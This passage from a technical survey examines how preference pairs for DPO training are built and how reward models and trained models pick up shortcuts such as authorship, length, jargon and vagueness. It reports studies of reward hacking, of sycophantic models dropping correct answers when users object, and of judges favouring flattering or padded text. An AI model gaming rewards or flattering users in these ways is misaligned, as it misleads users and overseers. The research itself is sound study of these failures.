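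None of this shows what the trained model learns from the gap. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the difference in ability between two source models from the difference in quality within a pair. They trained an 8B reasoning model on maths problems, taking the rejected answers from the same weak 3B model each time and varying the source of the chosen ones. Stronger sources barely changed the results in mathematics but steadily improved those in science and code. With stronger sources, the gap between chosen and rejected answers also widened on all five aspects of reasoning that a judge scored. On step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, it grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale.

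Lee and colleagues then tested whether the correctness of the final answer mattered, using pairs in which a single model had written both texts. The model being trained scored about 71.1 in mathematics beforehand. It reached 73.0 when correct answers were chosen over incorrect ones, and at least 71.9 with every other combination, even when wrong answers were chosen over right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but wrong solutions should usually contain worse reasoning than right ones, so a gain from preferring wrong solutions could equally mean that DPO helps this model somewhat whatever the labels are. A run with random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

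Their results on selecting pairs are more useful for teaching substance. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in rating worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable criterion for selecting pairs. A developer could therefore start by labelling pairs by source, which is cheap, and then use a judge to select those in which the stronger source reasoned better.

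Many pairs will fail that check. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known correct answers. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the labels were right in only about 66 per cent on reasoning tasks and in 84 to 89 per cent on agentic tasks. Such pairs were at most 24 per cent of the total, and in most of the others both answers were wrong. In one model family, training a stronger student to prefer the 7B model's answers to the 3B model's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

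### How much one habit gives away

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on how well someone could guess the labels from a spurious feature alone, rather than on occasional wrong labels.

Suppose the source of all the chosen texts uses bold headings in 90 per cent of its answers, and the source of all the rejected texts in 40 per cent. A classifier that sees only the headings picks the text that has them, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If the two models write independently, there are three cases:

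- Only the chosen text has headings in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent of pairs, and the classifier is right.
- Only the rejected text has them in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent, and the classifier is wrong.
- The texts are alike in the remaining 42 per cent, and the classifier is right in half of them, or 21 per cent of all pairs.

It therefore guesses 54 + 21 = 75 per cent of the labels without reading a word. With p_c and p_r as the rates at which the chosen and rejected sources show the feature, the same sum is:

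accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)]

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the products, which leaves ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the rejected source shows the feature more often, the classifier can pick the text without it, so the general formula is:

accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

The result doesn't depend on Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models' choices are independent. The classifier's advantage over a coin toss is half the difference between the 54 per cent and the 4 per cent, and that difference always equals p_c − p_r.

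The formula has no term for the number of pairs, and the two rates are properties of the source models. Adding more pairs from the same sources therefore doesn't change the gap, just as it doesn't change the spurious weights in the theory of Moya and colleagues.

Several weak habits can also identify the source when combined. Suppose each of three features appears in 80 per cent of one source's texts and 20 per cent of the other's, independently within each source. Each feature alone predicts 80 per cent of the labels correctly, and a classifier that follows the majority of the three predicts about 90 per cent.

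A bias can also cancel out across a dataset but remain within each part of it. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are business questions. The larger model uses numbered lists in 80 per cent of its maths answers and 20 per cent of its business answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. Both use lists half the time overall, so a developer who compares the totals finds no difference, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Within each subject, however, the gap is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80 per cent. A language model can easily tell a maths problem from a business question, so it can learn to favour lists in one and penalise them in the other.

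### Single pairs against a pool of models

To test the effect in training, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset designed for the small model OLMo2-1B, in which a judge model had ranked texts written by many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the texts with answers from a single pair of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one. They repeated this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

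Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score across four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 0.67 to a loss of 0.88. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved with the original data. When trained to prefer Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, three of them got worse and the other three improved by less.

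Yet reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen text, was about 27 per cent higher for the single-pair runs than for the original data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, with the model learning to recognise the sources instead of the better answers. Their argument assumes that the quality gap was equally large in both kinds of data, but outputs from a 4B and a 0.6B model probably differ more in quality than many of the pairs a judge has to rank. The higher reward accuracy could then partly reflect easier pairs, although that would not explain why benchmark scores did not improve.

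Length was an obvious shortcut in some of the data. The chosen text was longer in about 82 per cent of the Qwen3 pairs and 87 per cent of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55 per cent in the original dataset. But it was longer in slightly less than half of the OLMo 2 pairs, and OLMo2-1B did no better with those. Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other shortcuts in the answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 style features, including boxed results, bold text, bullet points and the number of mathematical symbols, and trained a simple classifier on those features alone.

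For an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias, the classifier had an 83 per cent chance of scoring a randomly selected "chosen" answer above a randomly selected "rejected" one (its AUROC). For another pair of models the figure was 100 per cent, so the classifier could separate the two kinds of answer perfectly without checking the arithmetic. This proves that a shortcut was available, at least in mathematics, but not that the trained models used it. Curci and colleagues did not manipulate the style features during training, because the relevant ones vary by subject and nobody could list them all in advance.

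They tested the explanation indirectly by adding source models. If the chosen text comes from different models, its habits should vary and become less useful for identifying it. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the answer from the higher tier. The table gives the average change in points over seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Nine source models | Many models, ranked by a judge |
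|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models, all except Mistral-7B, improved more with nine sources. Much of the gain came from the instruction-following test. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.11 points on that test but lost 3.11 on GSM8K.

In the nine-model dataset, the higher tier still always wins, so a classifier that could recognise all nine models' writing would get every label right. This probably explains part of the gap between this dataset and the judge's data. Adding more models makes each one harder to recognise, but authorship still predicts every label. With a judge it does not, because the judge can choose the weaker model's answer when that answer is better. In the heading example, if the model that uses headings 90 per cent of the time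 wrote the chosen text in only 70 per cent of pairs, the headings would predict 60 per cent of the labels instead of 75. Headings would still predict some labels if better models do use more of them, and Curci and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool does not remove this link.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a 7B OLMo 2 model and gained 5.0 points from a single pair, against 4.8 from the original judged data. Curci and colleagues did not test the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, and their benchmarks include no chat test scored by a judge. The models they trained were mostly smaller, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Single pairs can evidently work, but nobody has a reliable way to predict which ones will.

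### A habit that no single pair shows

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal test for one behaviour. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3's 7B model without long reasoning traces switched 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards.

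The researchers then retrained the model on only the pairs in which the chosen text came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected text from Qwen3 0.6B. The rate rose to 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels on the same texts, it fell to 0.6 per cent. The larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the trained model had evidently learned this difference. Pairs that a GPT judge selected from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

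Someone reading the data would not have found the problem. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed a model giving in wrongly. The chosen texts did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it.

The mathematics of DPO helps explain this. As with InfoNCE, the reward that best fits the labels depends on the ratio of a text's probability under the chosen source to its probability under the rejected one. A statistician would use the same ratio to decide which of the two models wrote the text. The reward model that best fits such a dataset is therefore an authorship test, and the trained model becomes more like the chosen source and less like the rejected one in every respect it can detect, good or bad.

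Blank and colleagues found that the ratio of the two sources' rates of giving in accounted for 76 per cent of the variation across their trained models. Larger models tend to give in more, so the ratio may partly reflect a general difference in ability. Blank and colleagues also tested only this kind of sycophancy, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the results with swapped labels are strong evidence that a trained model can pick up a source model's faults along with its strengths.

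### Human text against machine text

The formula's predictions are discouraging for pairs of human and model text, which seem a natural way to get rid of slop because people don't write like chatbots. The experiments above didn't test these predictions, since they all paired model text with other model text.

Suppose a dataset always labels the human answer as chosen, people wrote the better answer in 65 per cent of the pairs, and headings appear in 10 per cent of the human answers and 80 per cent of the machine ones. A judge that assessed quality perfectly would agree with 65 per cent of the labels. A judge that only preferred text without headings would agree with 85 per cent, so training would favour the worse judge. If that judge also avoided a few of the words that models use far more often than people do, which *Antislop* counted for a different purpose, agreement would approach 100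 per cent.

Delta learning offers little protection here, because it works when the gap in quality is large compared with the other differences between the sources. People and current models differ widely in style, but the gap in quality may be small or may favour the model. If models improved until people wrote the better answer in only 40 per cent of new pairs, most of the labels would be wrong about quality. Reward accuracy would hardly change, because human and model text would be as easy to tell apart as before.

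The human answer to the shop owner might be a forum reply: "Same thing happened to me last spring, probably a discount code." The machine answer might contain the calculation and the column to check. Labelling by author still makes the forum reply the chosen text. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to write short, casual sentences and to mention experiences it never had.

A developer can keep the human texts and avoid most of this by including them among both the chosen and the rejected texts. If people wrote half of each group within each subject, any feature that depends only on authorship would be equally common in both groups, and the formula would give 50 per cent. But someone would then have to judge which human answers are worse than a model's, which takes more work than labelling texts by their source.

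## Pairs made by revising, damaging or verifying a text

A developer can rewrite one text to produce the other in the pair, which avoids many of the differences between answers by two authors. The texts then differ only in the rewritten passages, so the label can depend only on those. But the rewriter also leaves traces in these passages, and a model can learn those instead of the difference in substance.

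### Improving an answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, whose APO objectives let a developer choose whether each text's probability rises or falls, also devised Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method for building pairs. The model to be trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected text. GPT-4 Turbo, told to act as a teacher making minimal improvements to a student's answer, then revises it to produce the chosen text. Its instructions are to reason about what needs improving, make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy everything else. The researchers started with 32,000 prompts and kept 29,000 pairs after discarding revisions that broke the format or changed the length too much.

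They built three other datasets from the same prompts. In one, they counted a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo as better than Llama's because of which model wrote it. The table compares all four datasets under the same training objective, APO-zero. Overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both texts, and gain is the best improvement on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard.

| How the chosen text arose | Overlap | Characters to change | Gain in points |
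|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picked one of two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4 had scored answers by other models | 18% | 1,203 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer | 24% | 1,607 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows are the most informative comparison. GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen text in both, so the strength of the model that wrote it can't explain why one dataset helped and the other hurt. The August version of the benchmark ranked the two datasets in the same order, with a gain of 5.95 points for one and a loss of 4.85 for the other. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts moved similarly during both training runs, so a developer could not have told from them which model was getting worse.

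D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the best CLAIR run closed 45 per cent of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. The score on trivia questions rose from 34.3 to 49.2, which accounts for about 4 points of the 7.65-point overall gain. The score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 43.7 to 39.0. Revisions of 29,000 answers to mostly unrelated prompts can hardly have taught the model that many trivia facts, so part of the gain may come from the model stating more clearly what it already knew.

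These revisions are also larger than "minimal" suggests. Turning a rejected answer into a chosen one takes over 1,100 single-character changes on average, about as much text as 180 words, and the two versions overlap only slightly more than two separate answers by Llama do. In one published example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the two to three, but it also adds a remark about "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital" and a longer conclusion that the example is "notably pertinent". The label therefore rewards padding as well as a substantive correction.

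The instruction to be "more engaging" encourages such padding, and a developer who cares about substance could remove that instruction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a reviser could also keep the length constant. Authorship is harder to remove as a cue, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote every changed word in the chosen texts. Before training, Llama assigned high probability to the rejected texts and low probability to the chosen ones, so the simple rule "prefer what Llama would not have written" fits the labels well. Each pair takes one request to a strong model, which is no more than a judge needs, but the model has to write a whole answer instead of a verdict.

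### Edits by trained writers

A human editor is slower but doesn't leave GPT-4 Turbo's habits in the chosen text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models and then edited by trained writers. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and received about eight edits each. Both versions of each paragraph have a quality score from 1 to 10.

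Each edited paragraph gives four training examples. In two, the judge picks the better of the two versions, which are shown once in each order so that position can't predict the label. In the other two, it scores one version at a time. The 1,000 paragraphs set aside for training give 4,000 examples, which is very few for preference training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the judges on 4,729 comparisons from five existing datasets. The best judge was ModernBERT-Large, a small model. Its results are most useful when compared with those of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text that doesn't measure quality and picks whichever text looks more human.

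| Texts compared | Edit-trained judge | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Long pieces by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, with votes from the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The top row is suspect because an authorship test gets a perfect score there. Without that row, the judge averages 67.9 per cent and the detector 56.2. The judge has evidently learned something besides authorship, and the fourth row supports this, since people wrote both texts. The judge does no better than chance on the chatbot answers, the set closest to what most users ask for. Chakrabarty and colleagues think noisy votes may be the cause. Another possibility is that a judge trained on literary paragraphs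 can't reliably tell whether an answer is useful.

A model trained on the edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the judge picked one revision per draft. Nine professional writers then ranked that revision, a random revision and the original draft, with three writers ranking each set. The judge's pick had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The judge agreed with the writers on 66 per cent of all pairs, and on 72.2 per cent of pairs whose scores were more than a point apart. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the judge only 55 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore use the score gap to decide which of the judge's verdicts to trust.

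The edits mostly address clichés, redundancy, overwrought prose and explanations of what readers should infer for themselves. Some of these are faults of thought, but many are features of machine-written style. The study is therefore a good test of training on expert judgements of writing, but only indirect evidence about training on expert judgements of substance. Shaib and colleagues came closer to training on substance with a small Qwen model that learned from copy-editors' marks for faults such as irrelevance and low density, although its precision and recall reached only about 0.3.

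A later experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues does vary the content. They retrained the judge and had it score texts that models wrote from either a 30-word prompt or a detailed one of about 180 words. The models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6 with the short prompt, and the newest models reached about 7 with the detailed one. The score may therefore respond to content, but the detailed prompts were often half to three-quarters as long as the paragraph itself, and a model could have raised its score by reusing their wording.

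For the same experiment, the researchers added 180 published paragraphs to the training data and scored them by source, giving every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every paragraph by a student a 7.5. The retrained judge then gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, which partly reflects those training labels.

Expert edits are expensive. The writers in the ranking study earned $100 for ranking ten sets of three short texts, or $10 a set. Even if an edit cost only $10, matching CLAIR's 29,000 pairs would cost $290,000.

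### Damaging a sound text

The reverse procedure makes a good text worse. It doesn't need a strong reviser, because damaging a text is easier than improving it. It also lets the developer choose exactly what to damage. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*. They found that about three-quarters of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips within otherwise sensible steps, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions or dropped terms.

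In one method, the model solves a problem several times, and the researchers keep a solution with the correct final answer. The same model then damages that solution one step at a time by replacing, swapping or deleting a few elements. About ten tokens change in each step, and a filter removes pairs that differ too much. DPO then trains the model to prefer the sound step over the damaged one, given the same correct steps before it. Because DPO can easily lower the probability of both texts when they are nearly identical, an extra term raises the probability of the sound text whenever it falls below its starting value.

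Training on one such pair per problem, together with an ordinary pair of a right and a wrong solution, raised Qwen2-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 52.2 to 59.9. Either kind of pair alone raised it to about 58, so adding the damaged pairs to the ordinary ones gained a little under two points. The damaged pairs also reduced wrong substitutions and dropped terms, which ordinary DPO did not. Misunderstandings of the problem, which were not among the injected errors, became more common after either kind of training. GPT-4o classified the errors, and a manual check confirmed 46 of 50 classifications.

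A model trained on damaged pairs thus seems to learn to avoid the inserted faults. Adding more damaged steps per problem lowered Qwen's scores. A random mixture of error types did better than mixtures dominated by one type.

Mathematics suits this method because nearly any change to a number or symbol makes a step wrong, so the label needs no checking. The label is less certain for prose, because deleting a sentence from a report may remove vital evidence or may improve the report. Xu and colleagues note that they have not tested their approach on reasoning that depends on knowledge, as in law, medicine and finance.

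Damaging a text can also introduce differences that give away the label, even when the label is certain to be correct. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, describe Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of over 55,000 pairs of computer programs. Its makers inserted unmarked bugs into the rejected program and added explanatory comments to the chosen one. In many pairs, the comments are the only difference. A model can therefore predict the labels from the comments alone, without detecting the bugs.

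Training on this dataset nevertheless raised a Llama model's score on HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7. HumanEval runs the code a model writes, so comments can't raise the score, and the model must have learned something about working programs. It may also have learned to write more comments, which HumanEval doesn't measure.

### One paragraph, revised and damaged

The shop owner's question shows how many things change in practice. Suppose a model drafts this paragraph, in which it has subtracted the percentages when it should have divided:

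> Orders rose 3 per cent and revenue fell 12 per cent, so the average order shrank by about 9 per cent. Probably a discount code is still running or customers bought cheaper products. The discount column of the sales export should show which.

A reviser with CLAIR's instructions might return the following:

> Orders rose 3 per cent and revenue fell 12 per cent, so the average order shrank by about 15 per cent (0.88 divided by 1.03 is 0.85). Probably a discount code is still running or customers bought cheaper products. The discount column of the sales export should show which.

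For the damaged pair, take the draft with 15 in place of 9 as the sound text. The instruction is now to replace specifics with generalities while keeping the tone and the number of words:

> Orders rose slightly and revenue fell noticeably, so the overall relationship between volume and value shifted somewhat over the whole period. Probably a pricing issue came up recently or customers changed their habits. The relevant part of the sales data should show which.

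| Feature | Draft (rejected) | Revision (chosen) | Sound text (chosen) | Damaged text (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average order | 9%, wrong | 15%, right | 15%, right | Missing |
| Calculation shown | No | Yes | No | No |
| Specific causes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Column to check | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Numbers in the text | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Words | 43 | 61 | 43 | 43 |
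| Letters and digits | 194 | 267 | 195 | 228 |
| Filler modifiers ("really", "somewhat") | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Commas and brackets | 1 comma | 2 commas, 1 pair of brackets | 1 comma | 1 comma |
| Addresses the reader as "you" | No | Yes | No | No |

The revision corrects the figure and supports it, as the developer wanted, but it is also 42 per cent longer and ends in a phrase that would suit any business report. Training on many such pairs would teach a model both to calculate properly and to add closing phrases like this one, and the developer would not control how much it learned of each.

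The damaged text has as many words, sentences and commas as the sound one, but 17 per cent more letters, because vague words tend to be long. A judge could therefore pick the sound text by its shorter words. It could also pick the text with more numbers, which works for the revised pair too. Mixing the two kinds of pair would at least partly cancel the preference based on length but reinforce the preference for numbers. A model that learned to prefer numbers would add figures to its answers whether or not they meant anything, and readers tend to take figures as a sign of careful work.

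The cleanest pair here is the draft and the sound text, which differ in a single number. This pair leaves almost no shortcut, but it trains a model to check arithmetic rather than recognize hollowness. Hollowness is spread over the whole text, so changing one number can't make a substantive paragraph hollow. The more hollowness a developer adds, the more the text's length, vocabulary and punctuation change. Counterfactual pairs that use the same numbers in both texts, but make them relevant in only one, would keep the model from treating the mere presence of numbers as a sign of substance.

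### Letting a checker decide

For some tasks, a program can determine which text is better. A test suite runs code and compares the results with the expected ones, while Lean checks formal proofs. The developer has a model make several attempts, then pairs one that passes with one that fails. Both texts come from the same model, and labeling them takes computing time instead of an expert's time.

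In a simple case, Xu and colleagues checked solutions against a reference answer and paired right ones with wrong ones. They sampled five attempts at each of about 9,000 problems and could use only the problems with at least one success and one failure. Sampling more attempts made more problems usable, but training on the larger set gave worse results. The researchers suspect that the model had little to learn from the additional problems because it nearly always solved or nearly always failed them.

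A checker makes the label reliable, but two separate attempts can still differ in method, length and layout, and any of these may correlate with failure. If a model's wrong solutions tend to ramble until they hit a length limit, for instance, training can pick up on brevity instead of correctness. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the work is sound. A solution can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel, and a program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper.

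Essays and reports lack even this much. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that "writing lacks verifiable rewards". Fact-checking would not catch the padded answer to the shop owner. The developer could write a test for this one question that requires the answer to put the fall in the average order between 14 and 16 per cent. But only someone who already knows the solution could write that test, and a model could pass it by inserting the figure under one of the padded answer's four bold headings.

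Research judgement is even harder to check. It may take a year of work to learn whether an idea deserved it, and the answer may still be unclear if the experiment fails for some other reason. A developer who trains only on checkable tasks has to hope that the model's accuracy carries over to tasks that are hard to check. There is a little evidence of transfer between neighbouring fields. After training on damaged and verified mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60.3 to 67.6 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. But code also has right answers, so this result doesn't show that accuracy would carry over to research judgement.

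### Checking labels with a reward model

Where no checker exists, a developer can use another model to assess the labels. Djuhera and colleagues did this for five public preference datasets, using a reward model called FsfairX to score both texts in every pair. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen text scored higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The proportion was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a weak argument.

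A disagreement rate of 20 to 30 per cent doesn't mean that this many labels are wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and that the reward model picks the better text 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

The reward model would disagree with 22 per cent of the labels, made up of 8.5 percentage points of wrong labels and 13.5 of correct ones. Deleting every pair with such a disagreement would therefore remove more correct labels than wrong ones, but it would reduce the share of wrong labels from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

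Some of the disputed labels are doubtful. GPT-4 sometimes gave both texts in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Removing disputed pairs from a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, also improved training slightly, raising the average benchmark score of a Llama model by 0.72 points and that of a Qwen model by 0.37. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the averages by 1.08 and 0.67, so a larger gap did not make a pair more useful for training.

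Djuhera and colleagues report larger gains from UltraMix, a selection of 190,000 pairs from all five datasets. It raised the Llama model's average to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. But UltraMix also has an adjusted mixture of tasks. An earlier version that relied on the quality and reward filters, without that adjustment, reached only 54.2.

FsfairX was itself trained on preference data, including UltraFeedback, so it is a poor independent check on that dataset or on TuluDPO, which draws on it. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model on two of the datasets and found similar distributions of score differences. This is reassuring about the overall rate of disagreement with the labels, but two models can disagree with equally many labels without disagreeing with the same ones, and they can share a bias. If both give higher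 scores to long, confident answers, they will agree with labels that favour such answers. They will disagree with labels where an expert preferred a short, correct answer to an impressive but empty one, and a filter based on their scores would delete those pairs.

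## Testing which distinction was learned

A developer who filters labels with a judge, or uses its scores as a reward, needs to know what the judge responds to. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show this, because those pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs. In the earlier two-feature example, a judge that followed length was more accurate on held-out pairs than one that followed substance.

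Held-out pairs show whether a model learned to judge substance or length only when the two criteria favor different answers. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 950 of 1,000 pairs. Both criteria then pick the same answer in those 950, so only the other 50 can show which one the model learned. Measuring accuracy on those 50 separately takes little effort and is worth doing. But they may be unusual, for instance because most of them come from questions that need only a one-line answer.

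A better test uses new pairs in which the developer controls what varies. The judge should show little preference between versions that differ only in style, but it should prefer the correct version when only the content differs and one version is wrong.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on five features common in model-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Vagueness matters most here, because text with many general claims and few specific ones is close to hollow by definition.

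To test how jargon affects the judge, GPT-4o answers a question, rewrites the answer with more jargon, then rewrites that version to remove the jargon. The judge compares the two rewrites. Comparing the jargon version with the original answer would be misleading, because GPT-4o may also have tidied sentences or dropped a detail while adding jargon. Since GPT-4o rewrote both versions the judge sees, jargon should be the main difference between them.

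The researchers made 100 such pairs per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because these needed expertise, and crowd workers judged the pairs for the other four features.

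Two measures compare the judges with these people:

skew = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the judge and the human majority choose differently

Skew and miscalibration can diverge. If a judge picks the jargon version in 50 of 100 pairs and people pick it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50 per cent, but miscalibration is 100 per cent. High skew is not necessarily a fault. Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6 per cent.

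Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference collection. On average, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of pairs, and for vagueness and jargon they differed more than half the time. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the vague version higher in about 61 per cent. People preferred the longer version in 33.7 per cent.

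On jargon, the reward models matched people's choices no better than if the two sets of choices had been unrelated. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs and people chose it in 20.9 per cent. Unrelated choices made at those rates would differ in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5 per cent of pairs.

Three general-purpose models that compared the texts directly (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

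### From the training data to the bias

The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one text in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

People therefore preferred jargon slightly more than half the time in the training data but rejected it in most of the test pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon stood out more in the test, where little else differed. In ordinary answers, jargon presumably often accompanies expertise, which would make it a stand-in for quality, like length in the two-feature example.

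Across the five features, reward models tended to choose the text with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to choose the text with less. The difference in the amount of a feature between two texts correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

The link to the training data is plausible but incomplete. The researchers didn't train a judge on data without the imbalance to see whether the bias disappeared. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was also about the same in the training data as in the test, so a simple imbalance in the labels probably doesn't fully explain the bias.

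### A repair, and what it left undone

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither text had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected text. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the judges' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of judges, hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven, however:

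| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Results for structure and sycophancy may have got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less than people did. Because the new pairs always put the list or flattery in the rejected text, training on them made the reward models penalise these features even where people had good reason to like them.

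The repaired judges still disagreed with people in almost a third of pairs. GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test data using the same prompts, so the judges may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's kind of vagueness and might miss another model's. Nobody trained a language model with a repaired judge to see whether the model's answers improved.

### What the rewrites and the majorities hide

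Rewriting an answer to change one feature usually changes others too. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. The reward models' strong preference for structure could therefore explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. A developer can catch this by measuring length, formatting and vocabulary in both versions and discarding pairs that differ in more than the target feature.

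The human majority is also a weaker standard than it sounds. The published agreement rates imply that the three votes were unanimous on only about 16 per cent of the length pairs and 22 per cent of the sycophancy pairs. Random votes between two options would be unanimous 25 per cent of the time, though some of the dissenting votes may have been ties. No judge could closely match a majority this divided. The votes were unanimous on 57 per cent of the vagueness pairs, so that result is more reliable, although the voters knew what the study was about.

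People also chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a judge that did the same would have looked well calibrated. Low miscalibration on structure likewise means that the judges prefer lists about as often as people do, which doesn't show whether the answers with lists are better.

### Changing the content and keeping the style

A contrast set consists of test examples, each edited slightly so that the right answer changes. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025) illustrates this with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model that decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

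The model got 89.8 per cent right on ordinary test examples but only 74.9 per cent on a contrast set, which a program had made by adding negations, swapping in antonyms and making similar edits. In a sample of 20 errors, the most common cause was heavy overlap in wording, which tended to make the model predict that one sentence implied the other.

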